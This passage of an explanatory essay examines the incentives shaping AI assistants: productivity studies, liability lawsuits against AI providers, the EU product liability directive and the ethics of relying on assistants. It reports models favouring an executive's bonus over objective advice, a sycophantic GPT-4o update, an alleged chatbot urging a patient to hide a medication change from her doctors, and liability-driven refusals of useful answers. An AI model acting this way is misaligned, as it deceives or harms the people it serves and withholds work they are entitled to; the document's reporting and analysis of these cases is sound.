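| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. Most had more new apps than before, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

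The researchers think that people have become the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows it. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. If C is the amount of code, H is the amount of human work, and both start at 1 with equal weight, then

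output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of human work stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, tripling it by 24%, and an unlimited supply of code by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, and the researchers' model has several such stages, but the calculation shows how a huge gain in one task can produce only a modest gain in the finished product.

A buyer's view of an AI tool therefore depends on what the buyer measures. A salesperson could point to a 180% increase in commits, a manager would see 30% more releases, and the finance department might see no increase in customers. The study does not cover software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, where the results could differ.

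#### A company that doubled its target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one such business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise may have had causes other than AI. A more cautious estimate of AI's effect, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is an increase of 46%.

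Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. By a cautious estimate, AI accounted for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, or about $61 per pull request. This excludes spending on other tools and the time people spent on reviews. That is cheap compared with a programmer's salary, provided the changes were worth having.

He and colleagues found little sign that developers had gamed the target. Pull requests got larger, which would not have happened if people had split their work into smaller pieces, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed roughly flat. But the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The company could see what a pull request cost,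 but its target did not measure the pull request's value or the problems that might appear later because nobody had reviewed it.

The company had many newer projects and put no limit on AI spending, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

#### Feeling faster

A buyer that cannot measure results may ask its staff whether the tool helps, but their answers can be misleading. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were free to use AI. The developers believed AI had made them roughly a fifth faster, an error of about 40 percentage points. METR (2025) considered this misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

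The slowdown did not recur in a later trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took about 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took about 4% less, though neither result rules out no effect. METR (2026) says these figures are unreliable and probably understate the time saved, because some developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers also held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. A company would have the same problem if it tried to measure the tool's value before a renewal by taking it away from half of its staff.

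People may still have been overestimating AI's benefits in early 2026, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People may use the time they save for things that were not worth doing before, such as an attractive dashboard that their project hardly needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined the public work of two people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

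These findings weaken the argument for business buyers, but supporters have a reasonable reply. He and colleagues point out that computers raised productivity in the late twentieth century only after companies had reorganised their work around them. The developers in their study needed about nine months with AI to double their output. The flat 37% may therefore describe companies that are still learning to use AI. If so, the benefits will come later. For now, though, many of these companies are renewing contracts because they expect a benefit, so a provider can win their business before it has delivered one.

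### When the buyer is not the user

Even a company that measured everything correctly would be measuring its own benefit. If the assistant costs a restaurant chain's menus well, the chain's profits rise and it renews the contract. A manager who no longer costs menus may lose the skill and then struggle to get a job in a restaurant that expects it. That loss does not appear in the chain's accounts. The chain might even gain, because managers with fewer skills are easier to replace and have fewer other jobs open to them. A manager who would rather keep the skill can try to persuade her employer, but she cannot cancel the contract.

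Senior staff also seem to suffer fewer drawbacks. In the McKinsey survey, 47% of middle managers and individual contributors reported at least one negative effect of using AI at work, such as more stress, mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work. The figure was 31% among executives and senior managers, who are more likely to decide whether to renew.

Some employers reward the use of AI itself. In 2025, according to He et al., Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. The 2026 McKinsey survey suggests that the practice has spread beyond a few technology companies. It lists counting employees' use of AI in performance reviews as a best practice, and finds it more common among the organisations that report the largest gains from AI. When an employee's review depends on how much she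 uses an assistant, her use is poor evidence that it helps her.

AI assistants also create extra work for their users' colleagues. Platformer describes "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance, so someone else has to fix it. It cites a CNBC finding that about 40% of workslop comes from peers and at least 16% from people higher up. A manager who generates a report in five minutes may be delighted with the assistant, but the provider will not hear from the person who spends the afternoon correcting it.

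#### Whose side the assistant takes

An assistant may also favour one person over the company that pays for it. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut a research programme or a marketing campaign. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, the company was on course to miss that target by $30,000, and a cut could close the gap. In the other half, it was on course to meet the target without a cut. The researchers also told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. They gave all the models the same facts about the investment and told them to be objective.

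When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 3.5% for models that reported to the board and 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor. When the investment had no effect on operating income, the bonus made no detectable difference to the recommended cuts.

The gap between the chief executive and the auditor is only borderline evidence of favouritism, with a p-value of 0.065 on a one-sided test. A follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence. All the models reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The threat to the bonus increased the recommended cut by 12.2% of the budget when the bonus was the chief executive's and by 4.2% when it was the other executive's.

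Three of the eight models showed no significant sign of favouring the chief executive. The study included old models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini, so newer ones may behave differently. A company can also reduce this bias through its instructions. When So and Imas told the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence their advice, its effect fell from 9.7% of the budget to 1.9%.

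The experiment tested a conflict of interest between an executive and his company, not between an employer and its staff, and it does not show that commercial pressure caused the bias. But it weakens the assumption that a company will notice bad advice because the advice costs it money, since the executive who approves the renewal may have benefited from that advice.

### Whether private users benefit too

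If providers sell the same model to businesses and individuals, the caterer could benefit from the chain's tests. A provider that reduces the model's mistakes on the chain's 500 old orders will probably reduce its mistakes on her invoices too. The benefit should be greatest for faults that businesses can count and that cost them money, such as wrong totals and invented facts.

The effect of business demand should be smaller for personal advice, because few companies have a reason to test whether an assistant takes an employee's side in a quarrel with her sister. Business demand also has not removed one-sided arguments, which Conlon and Schwardmann found in all 54 models they tested.

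Providers also adjust their consumer products separately from the models they supply to businesses. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on ChatGPT users, and first tried to fix it by changing ChatGPT's instructions. A business that builds its own product on a model can write its own instructions. The same model could be brief and exact in the chain's ordering system, and warm and talkative with the caterer at midnight. Improvements in the model's basic abilities will probably reach her, but how it talks to her depends more on what other private users like.

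Some of what businesses want may suit other users badly. Companies mostly buy assistants to get work done, so providers have a reason to train models that take on a task and finish it. That is usually what an employee with 200 orders to process needs. But a caterer who asks whether she should learn to keep her own accounts needs an assistant that will let her do the work herself.

A few businesses may want that too. An accountancy firm needs its trainees to become capable accountants, so it has a reason to pay for an assistant that makes them work through the figures themselves, and it can measure their progress by their exam results. If enough firms asked for such an assistant, providers might build one and sell it to the caterer as well.

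## Liability for harm

When a customer leaves, the provider loses only her future payments, but a court can make it pay for harm it has already done, even to someone on a free plan who never brought in revenue.

### When a precaution pays

A provider that cares only about money will take a precaution if it costs less than the payouts it avoids:

B < p × D × q

Here B is the cost of the precaution, p is how much it reduces the chance of harm, D is the damages, and q is the chance that the provider has to pay them. Learned Hand, an American judge, used a similar formula in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. He left out q because he was asking how much care the owner owed to others, and victims lose just as much when they can't prove their case.

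Suppose a provider could build a system that recognises users in crisis and connects them with a person. It would cost $10 million a year and prevent five serious injuries or deaths a year, each worth $10 million in damages. If victims or their families win 60% of the time, the system saves the provider $30 million a year in payouts, so the provider builds it. If they win only 10% of the time, it saves $5 million, and the provider does better by paying the occasional claim. The system would still prevent $50 million of harm a year, but the provider has no financial reason to build it unless claimants win more than 20% of the time.

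When few victims win in court, courts can make up for it by awarding more to those who do. The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should do this. If only one victim in ten wins, an award ten times as large restores the full incentive to avoid harm.

The cost of a precaution, B, also includes any business it loses. If a change made ChatGPT slightly less appealing and reduced OpenAI's annual revenue by 0.1%, the company would lose about $50 million, more than the crisis system saves even when victims usually win their cases. Liability therefore gives a provider more reason to add safeguards that most users never notice than to make its assistant less agreeable.

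### Product, service or speech

Injured users in the United States mostly rely on claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn. If a food mixer injures the caterer, she can claim negligence if the manufacturer skipped an inspection that a careful company would have carried out. She can claim defective design if the blades kept turning with the lid open and a cheap switch would have stopped them, and in many states she can win this claim without showing that anyone was careless. She can claim failure to warn if the manufacturer knew that the bowl could shatter in a dishwasher and didn't tell her. Whichever claim she brings, she also has to show that the fault caused her injury.

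Defective design claims apply to products, so providers argue that their assistants aren't products. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a Florida court in October that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product. If an assistant is a service, users generally have to prove that the provider was careless. The First Amendment may also block some claims if the assistant's answers are speech.

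*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, gives the best-known precedent for the speech argument. In 1988, two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe. They sued the publisher and lost, because the appeals court feared that liability would deter people from writing about anything that could lead to an injury. FIRE thinks much of the same reasoning applies to an assistant's factual answers. But it accepts that an assistant can also be a companion, or an agent that acts in the world, and that the First Amendment may not protect every role equally.

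According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), American courts have begun to look at individual features, asking whether each works like something product law already covers, such as a warning, a default setting or a safeguard. EPIC, a privacy group, describes a case in which a court took a similar approach to social media feeds. The court found that a personalised feed expresses no message and is only "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests."

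If courts treat assistants this way, a provider could be liable for a feature that makes users feel guilty for leaving, even where the First Amendment protects the assistant's advice. That would suit cases about engagement tactics, but the caterer objects to her assistant's advice to send in her receipts, so her complaint is much closer to the one about the mushroom book.

### The leading cases

#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

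An early ruling concerned a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares, and it said that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. When Moffatt sought the discount, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

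The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Reporters soon noticed that the chatbot was no longer on the website, though the airline may have had other reasons for removing it.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It also ruled against a business that used a chatbot, not a company that sells a general-purpose assistant. But the case shows that liability can work well when a false answer costs someone a known sum and a record of the conversation survives.

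#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. Her claims included defective design, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company replied that the First Amendment barred the suit and that product liability law does not cover a service or "intangible content and ideas".

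In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She declined for the time being to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas in its conversations. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* therefore overstates her decision. She also kept Google and the app's two founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, considered that especially important for future suits.

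The parties announced a settlement in January 2026 without publishing its terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. In November 2025, before any court had ordered it to pay, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a drastic change for an app popular with teenagers. The company also faced other lawsuits and pressure from regulators, so Garcia's suit probably wasn't the only cause.

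#### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed instructions, and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety and failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he described having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

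OpenAI also blamed Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company cited its terms, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide and tell them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped Raine with other cases alleging that ChatGPT caused mental health crises and suicides, so that the parties can share evidence and the court can settle common legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. By late November there was no report of a verdict, settlement or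 trial date in Raine.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT anyway. Thubron writes that after the suit it barred ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but a month later relaxed its limits on conversations about mental health. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has since said that some of that version's protections don't work as intended, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

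#### Later suits

FIRE reports that one tracker now lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes how law firms have started to advertise for clients harmed by chatbots, so more cases will probably follow. The advertising raises q because it helps victims find the lawyers they need to win.

Some newer cases concern ordinary advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued over her death. They allege that GPT-4o planned a 25-day withdrawal from her seizure medication and urged her not to tell her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached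 Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that these claims are unproven and that OpenAI had not yet answered them in court. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she is thought to have died.

Other suits seek to hold OpenAI liable for violence by its users. Families of people shot at Florida State University in 2025 allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that on 25 November OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the families' amended claims. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, the company argues that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a dangerous patient (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

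Judges have mostly ruled on procedure so far. In April a federal judge let a suit against OpenAI proceed alongside a related state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The suit was brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. In July Google failed to get a defamation suit dismissed over false statements its AI made about the activist Robby Starbuck, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. Neither ruling decides who was right, so providers are responding to an estimate of q that could prove far too high or far too low.

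### New rules on who pays

#### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes some of this uncertainty. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even if it runs in the cloud or a company gives it away in the course of business. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and a substantial update can count as a new product. Injured people have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. A company cannot use its terms of service to escape this liability.

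The rules on evidence may matter more. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. In the crisis system example, rules like these might raise q from 10% to 30%. The expected saving would then rise from $5 million to $15 million, enough to justify building the system.

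The directive still leaves gaps. Its preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product, so a provider might argue that a wrong answer is only information. The directive also excludes purely economic loss, so the caterer has no claim under it if she loses money on her wedding menus because she never learned to read her own accounts.

#### American laws on companion chatbots

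Some American states have passed laws about chatbots that simulate relationships with users. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer those who show them to crisis services, and remind users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

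California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed minimum makes it worthwhile to sue over harm that is hard to value. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted rewards that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that provision.

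It is unclear how far these laws cover general-purpose assistants. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. In November, parents filed a suit over Google's Gemini that may test this. They allege that Gemini helped their 13-year-old daughter plan a suicide, which she did not attempt, and that by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. One of their claims is under the California law, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. Google says its AI search features direct people in crisis to support.

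#### Insurance

Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates. If an insurer pays the claims and charges careful and careless providers the same premium, providers save little by taking precautions. An insurer that charges riskier providers more preserves the incentive, and may also inspect them more closely than any customer could.

Some insurers would rather not cover claims arising from generative AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude such claims from general business cover. In July, a Claims Journal headline described growing interest in such exclusions. Because the clauses are optional, a business may still be able to find cover.

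A large provider without insurance has to pay for its own mistakes, which gives it a stronger reason to avoid them. A start-up with $5 million has less to fear, because it can't lose more than that. Insurance exclusions also affect companies that use assistants. If a restaurant chain's policy no longer covers bad advice from a chatbot, the chain may ask the provider to agree to pay any claims, and the provider will want to know how often it would have to pay.

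### Harm that courts can't trace

The families suing OpenAI allege grave harm involving a single provider, and there is a record of what its assistant wrote. Even they face long disputes about causation, and someone who gradually loses a skill has a much weaker case.

Suppose an assistant encourages a million people to hand over work they would have been better off learning to do, and each loses $500 as a result. The provider could prevent this $500 million of harm by spending $10 million to change the assistant. But few people would hire a lawyer to recover $500. If one person in a thousand obtained compensation, the provider would pay $500,000, far less than the change would cost, so it would leave the assistant as it is.

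The caterer would struggle to prove her case even if she sued. She would have to show that, without the assistant, she would have kept up her bookkeeping, that doing so would have saved her money, and that the assistant's advice was to blame rather than her own wish for free evenings. If she had used two assistants, each provider could blame the other.

When bias is mild, even better evidence about one person can't always show whether it caused that person's harm. In the experiment on drug advertising, models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the ad and 35% without it. Suppose a real assistant behaved the same way, the ad never made it reject the drug when it would otherwise have chosen it, and the drug turned out worse for patients than the alternative. Of every 48 patients who received the drug, 35 would have received it anyway and 13 received it because of the ad. Each patient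 could show about a 27% chance (13/48) that the ad made the difference. Civil courts usually require proof that the ad more likely than not caused the harm, so all 48 could lose, even though the ad harmed 13 of them.

### Refusals and disclaimers

Liability can also make an assistant less useful. FIRE argues that developers who face broad liability for advice will restrict their models' answers, starting with practical subjects such as which chemicals to use in a bathroom.

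Liability can lead a provider to withhold answers that do more good than harm. Suppose a certain kind of medical answer benefits 10,000 people by $50 each and injures one person, who suffers $200,000 of harm. The total benefit is $500,000, well above the harm. But the provider earns perhaps 10 cents an answer, or $1,000 in all. If it has a 30% chance of having to pay for the injury, its expected liability is $60,000, so it will refuse to answer. A doctor faces some of the same pressure but earns far more from each patient. An assistant's users also can't sue the provider over advice they never received.

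Bowen Wan's parents want a strict rule on prescription advice. Their lawyers point out that under OpenAI's published rules for its models, copyright is a firm limit that users can't override, while the guidance on medical advice carries less weight. They argue that the company could have made prescription advice off-limits too. If their allegations are true, a refusal might have saved her life. But IBTimes UK reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and some of them need to understand a prescription when they can't reach a doctor.

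A disclaimer costs the provider less than a refusal or a better answer. In the formula, both a real precaution and a disclaimer can reduce the provider's expected bill, but the precaution lowers p, the chance of harm, while the disclaimer may lower only q, the chance of having to pay. OpenAI's defence in Raine relied partly on terms that tell users not to depend on ChatGPT alone. If an assistant ends every answer about sales tax by telling the caterer to consult an accountant, the disclaimer helps her only if she consults one.

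Courts can limit this by giving little weight to warnings that everyone ignores, and the European directive bars companies from excluding liability by contract. Liability can also be narrower than critics fear. A rule against encouraging someone to hide a medication change from her doctor would have addressed one of the worst allegations in the Wan case without stopping ChatGPT from explaining what the drug does.

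### What states, class actions and discovery can add

Supporters of liability reply that victims don't have to sue one at a time, because state attorneys general can act for all of them. Under many consumer-protection laws, attorneys general can seek penalties without proving how much any particular person lost.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. They also allege harm to users' critical thinking, and they cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase engagement and build dependency. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed later in October with a suit that also alleges users have lost critical thinking skills, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton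 Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). These are still only allegations, but they bring the critics' worry about lost skills before a court.

The sums could be large. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children in a settlement over social media (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That is more than a third of OpenAI's annual revenue. Even a 5% chance of paying as much would be an expected loss of $900 million, enough to justify some expensive precautions.

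However, a suit about deception may change a company's claims more than its products. OpenAI could satisfy part of the complaint by making more modest claims about ChatGPT. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the states also want changes to the company's safety practices, but most of the harms they describe are physical or lead to physical harm. A court could grant everything the states ask for on suicide and medical advice without changing how readily the caterer's assistant takes her receipts.

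Class actions let many people with small losses share one case. In the example of the million users, a suit with a 5% chance of recovering the full $500 million would cost the provider an expected $25 million, enough to justify the $10 million change. According to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Apple has agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers who say it misled them about its AI features, with an estimated $70 million going to lawyers.

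The iPhone buyers all said they had paid too much for a feature Apple had advertised. But among users who delegated their accounts, some lost a valuable skill while others gained free evenings without losing anything important, so a judge might refuse to treat them as a class. OpenAI's terms have also required American consumers to settle most disputes in individual arbitration.

Discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, may influence providers more than the damages do. Chambers notes that a company can win on the law and still face expensive discovery into its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. If each of the five serious cases in the first example costs $2 million to defend, preventing them saves another $10 million. The crisis system is then worth building even if victims win only 10% of the time.

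Lawsuits can also bring out documents that show what a company knew. So far, the public has learned why OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update mainly from employees and the company's own account. The coordinated California cases could force OpenAI to produce its records of that decision. But a judge may seal them, as has happened with Raine's chat logs, or a settlement could end the process before anyone sees them.

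Liability also gives providers a reason not to investigate harm, because plaintiffs can obtain the findings through discovery. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania was useful to the public, but a plaintiff could use it to argue that the company knew of the danger. If a provider tested whether its customers were losing skills and found that they were, it would have created evidence against itself. Courts could discourage providers from avoiding such tests by treating a failure to test as negligent, but they would first have to accept that a lost skill is a harm the provider should have looked for.

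## Whether deeper reliance is warranted

Whether losing a skill harms users depends partly on what they get in exchange. Most people can't work out a square root by hand or diagnose their own chest pain. They use a calculator and see a doctor, and they are better off than if they tried to do these things themselves.

Defenders of AI assistants argue that growing reliance on them is sensible, as it is with any tool that improves and gets cheaper. A caterer who trusted an assistant with nothing in 2023, with emails in 2024 and with her accounts in 2026 may have noticed that it was getting better. Use is just as likely to rise when people judge an assistant well as when it manipulates them, so critics can't make their case from rising use alone.

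### Relying on people who know more

The best-known philosophical defence of this kind of reliance is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig noted that he believed smoking causes lung cancer without having any of the evidence himself. He could perhaps have gathered the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. He argued that a person can still be rational in holding a belief if she has good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons for it, even if she could not follow those reasons.

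Hardwig argued that someone who insists on judging everything for herself will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Experts also have to rely on others. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Just collecting the data took about 50 physicists perhaps 50 person-years. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how the team arrived at a given number.

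The caterer can use the same argument. If she has good reason to think her assistant understands sales tax, she can rely on it without understanding sales tax herself.

But Hardwig allowed that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer if the expert "is not a disinterested, neutral witness". He thought bias may matter more to laypeople than to an expert's peers, because peers can test the expert's argument themselves.

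In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and listed the experts' interests among the things she should consider. He cited a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. Companies may have paid for studies of drugs that already looked promising, so the gap does not prove dishonesty. But a reader who knows only a study's conclusion and its sponsor has some reason to discount the conclusion. Goldman worried more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because a second opinion then helps much less. The bias that every AI provider shares would be of this kind.

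Goldman thought an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. The caterer can check her assistant's invoice totals in much the same way, but not its advice to hand over her accounts.

An assistant's advice that the caterer should let it do her accounts is weak evidence that she should, because its maker may earn more if she relies on it. A calculator doesn't raise this problem, since its maker earns nothing from each extra sum and it can't advise its owner on whether to learn arithmetic. The caterer can reasonably trust the assistant's bookkeeping and still discount its advice to delegate. She would face the same conflict of interest with a human bookkeeper, and it doesn't make reliance irrational in either case.

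### A test for delegation

She needs some other way to decide. Suppose a task is worth V if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Someone who does it herself succeeds with probability p and bears a cost c in time, effort and money. The assistant succeeds with probability pₐ and costs her cₐ. If delegating also means losing a skill that would have been worth S to her later, she should delegate when

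pₐV − cₐ − S > pV − c

The table shows this for a task worth 100. All the numbers are invented.

| | Chance of success | Cost | Future skill loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it herself | 80% | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Delegate | 75% | 5 | 0 | 70 |
| Delegate and check the result | 90% | 13 | 0 | 77 |
| Delegate and lose a useful skill | 75% | 5 | 25 | 45 |

The assistant is slightly worse at the task than the user, but it saves her so much effort that delegating has a net benefit of 20. If delegating also leads to a future loss of skill worth 25, she is better off doing the task herself.

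The formula also supports the defenders' point about rising use. If there is no skill loss, delegating beats doing the task herself once the assistant succeeds more than 55% of the time. Suppose last year's model succeeded 50% of the time and this year's succeeds 75% of the time. Everyone in her position should then start delegating at about the same time, and reliance would surge without any manipulation.

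Other changes favour caution. Failure sometimes does harm, as when a tax return contains a mistake. If each failure costs an extra 400, the assistant's lower success rate wipes out its advantage of 20. Checking can help a lot, as the third row shows, but she can check the accounts only if she knows something about bookkeeping, so if she loses that skill she also loses the best option in the table.

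The skill loss is the hardest number to estimate. The figure of 25 could stand for a 5% chance of losing 500 because she can't see that her wedding menus lose money. If the chance is really 3%, she should delegate. It also matters whether she loses the skill once or a little more each month. If she gains 20 every month, a single loss of 25 is worth accepting, but losing another 25 every month is not.

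### Over-reliance and under-reliance

By this test, over-reliance means delegating a task or accepting an answer when the user would have been better off doing the task or checking the answer. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake. The caterer would make it if she spent every Sunday on accounts she hated, gained nothing from and got wrong more often than the assistant would.

Experiments usually measure reliance more narrowly, by whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, describe over-reliance as people following a model's decisions when those decisions are wrong. Researchers can give participants questions with known answers, along with advice that is sometimes wrong. The share of wrong advice that people follow measures over-reliance, and the share of right advice that they reject measures under-reliance.

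The two definitions can give different results. Suppose an assistant is right about 75 questions out of 100, and someone accepts every answer. She followed all 25 wrong answers, so her over-reliance rate is 100%. But if she would have got only 60 right alone, and checking would have taken all day, accepting everything may have been her best choice. A person can also score perfectly in such an experiment while losing a skill, which researchers can detect only by testing that person without the assistant.

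### What usage data can show

Providers have records of millions of conversations, but these are little help in judging whether reliance is warranted. They do show that people use assistants to learn as well as to delegate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that users wanted information or advice in about 49% of messages and asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft or a plan, in 40%. About a tenth of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching.

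Later data from Anthropic is also mixed. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reports that people collaborated with Claude in roughly 57% of conversations and handed the task over in 43%. The most common pattern, at 32.6%, was to give an instruction and take the result. Coursework made up about one in eight conversations. About 47% of a separate set of 574,740 student conversations were direct requests with little further engagement.

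Fan argues that the same request can affect people differently. A lawyer who has written a thousand letters loses little by asking for a draft of the next one, but a student who asks for an essay may miss what writing it was supposed to teach. Conversation records show the request and the output, but not whether the person can do the task alone or ever needs to.

#### Emotional dependence

People can also come to depend on an assistant emotionally. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the research with the MIT Media Lab that linked long daily use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes. In one of its two studies, OpenAI ran automated classifiers on nearly 40 million interactions to look for signs of empathy, affection or support, and surveyed some of the users. The vast majority of conversations contained none. Even among the heaviest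 users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group had many emotional conversations, and its members were more likely to say they considered ChatGPT a friend.

In the other study, MIT ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, who used ChatGPT by text or voice for personal, practical or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness, but with less emotional dependence at moderate levels of use. Practical conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. A more engaging voice did not lead to worse results than a neutral one.

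This is moderately reassuring about the typical user. It also suggests that people can become attached to a tool that doesn't act like a companion. But participants reported their own feelings, the study lasted only four weeks, and the findings had not been peer-reviewed when OpenAI published them. OpenAI also warns that averages could hide effects on the small group of users with the strongest attachment.

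### Learning with an assistant

The best evidence on lost skills comes from experiments in which people learn something with AI and then take a test without it.

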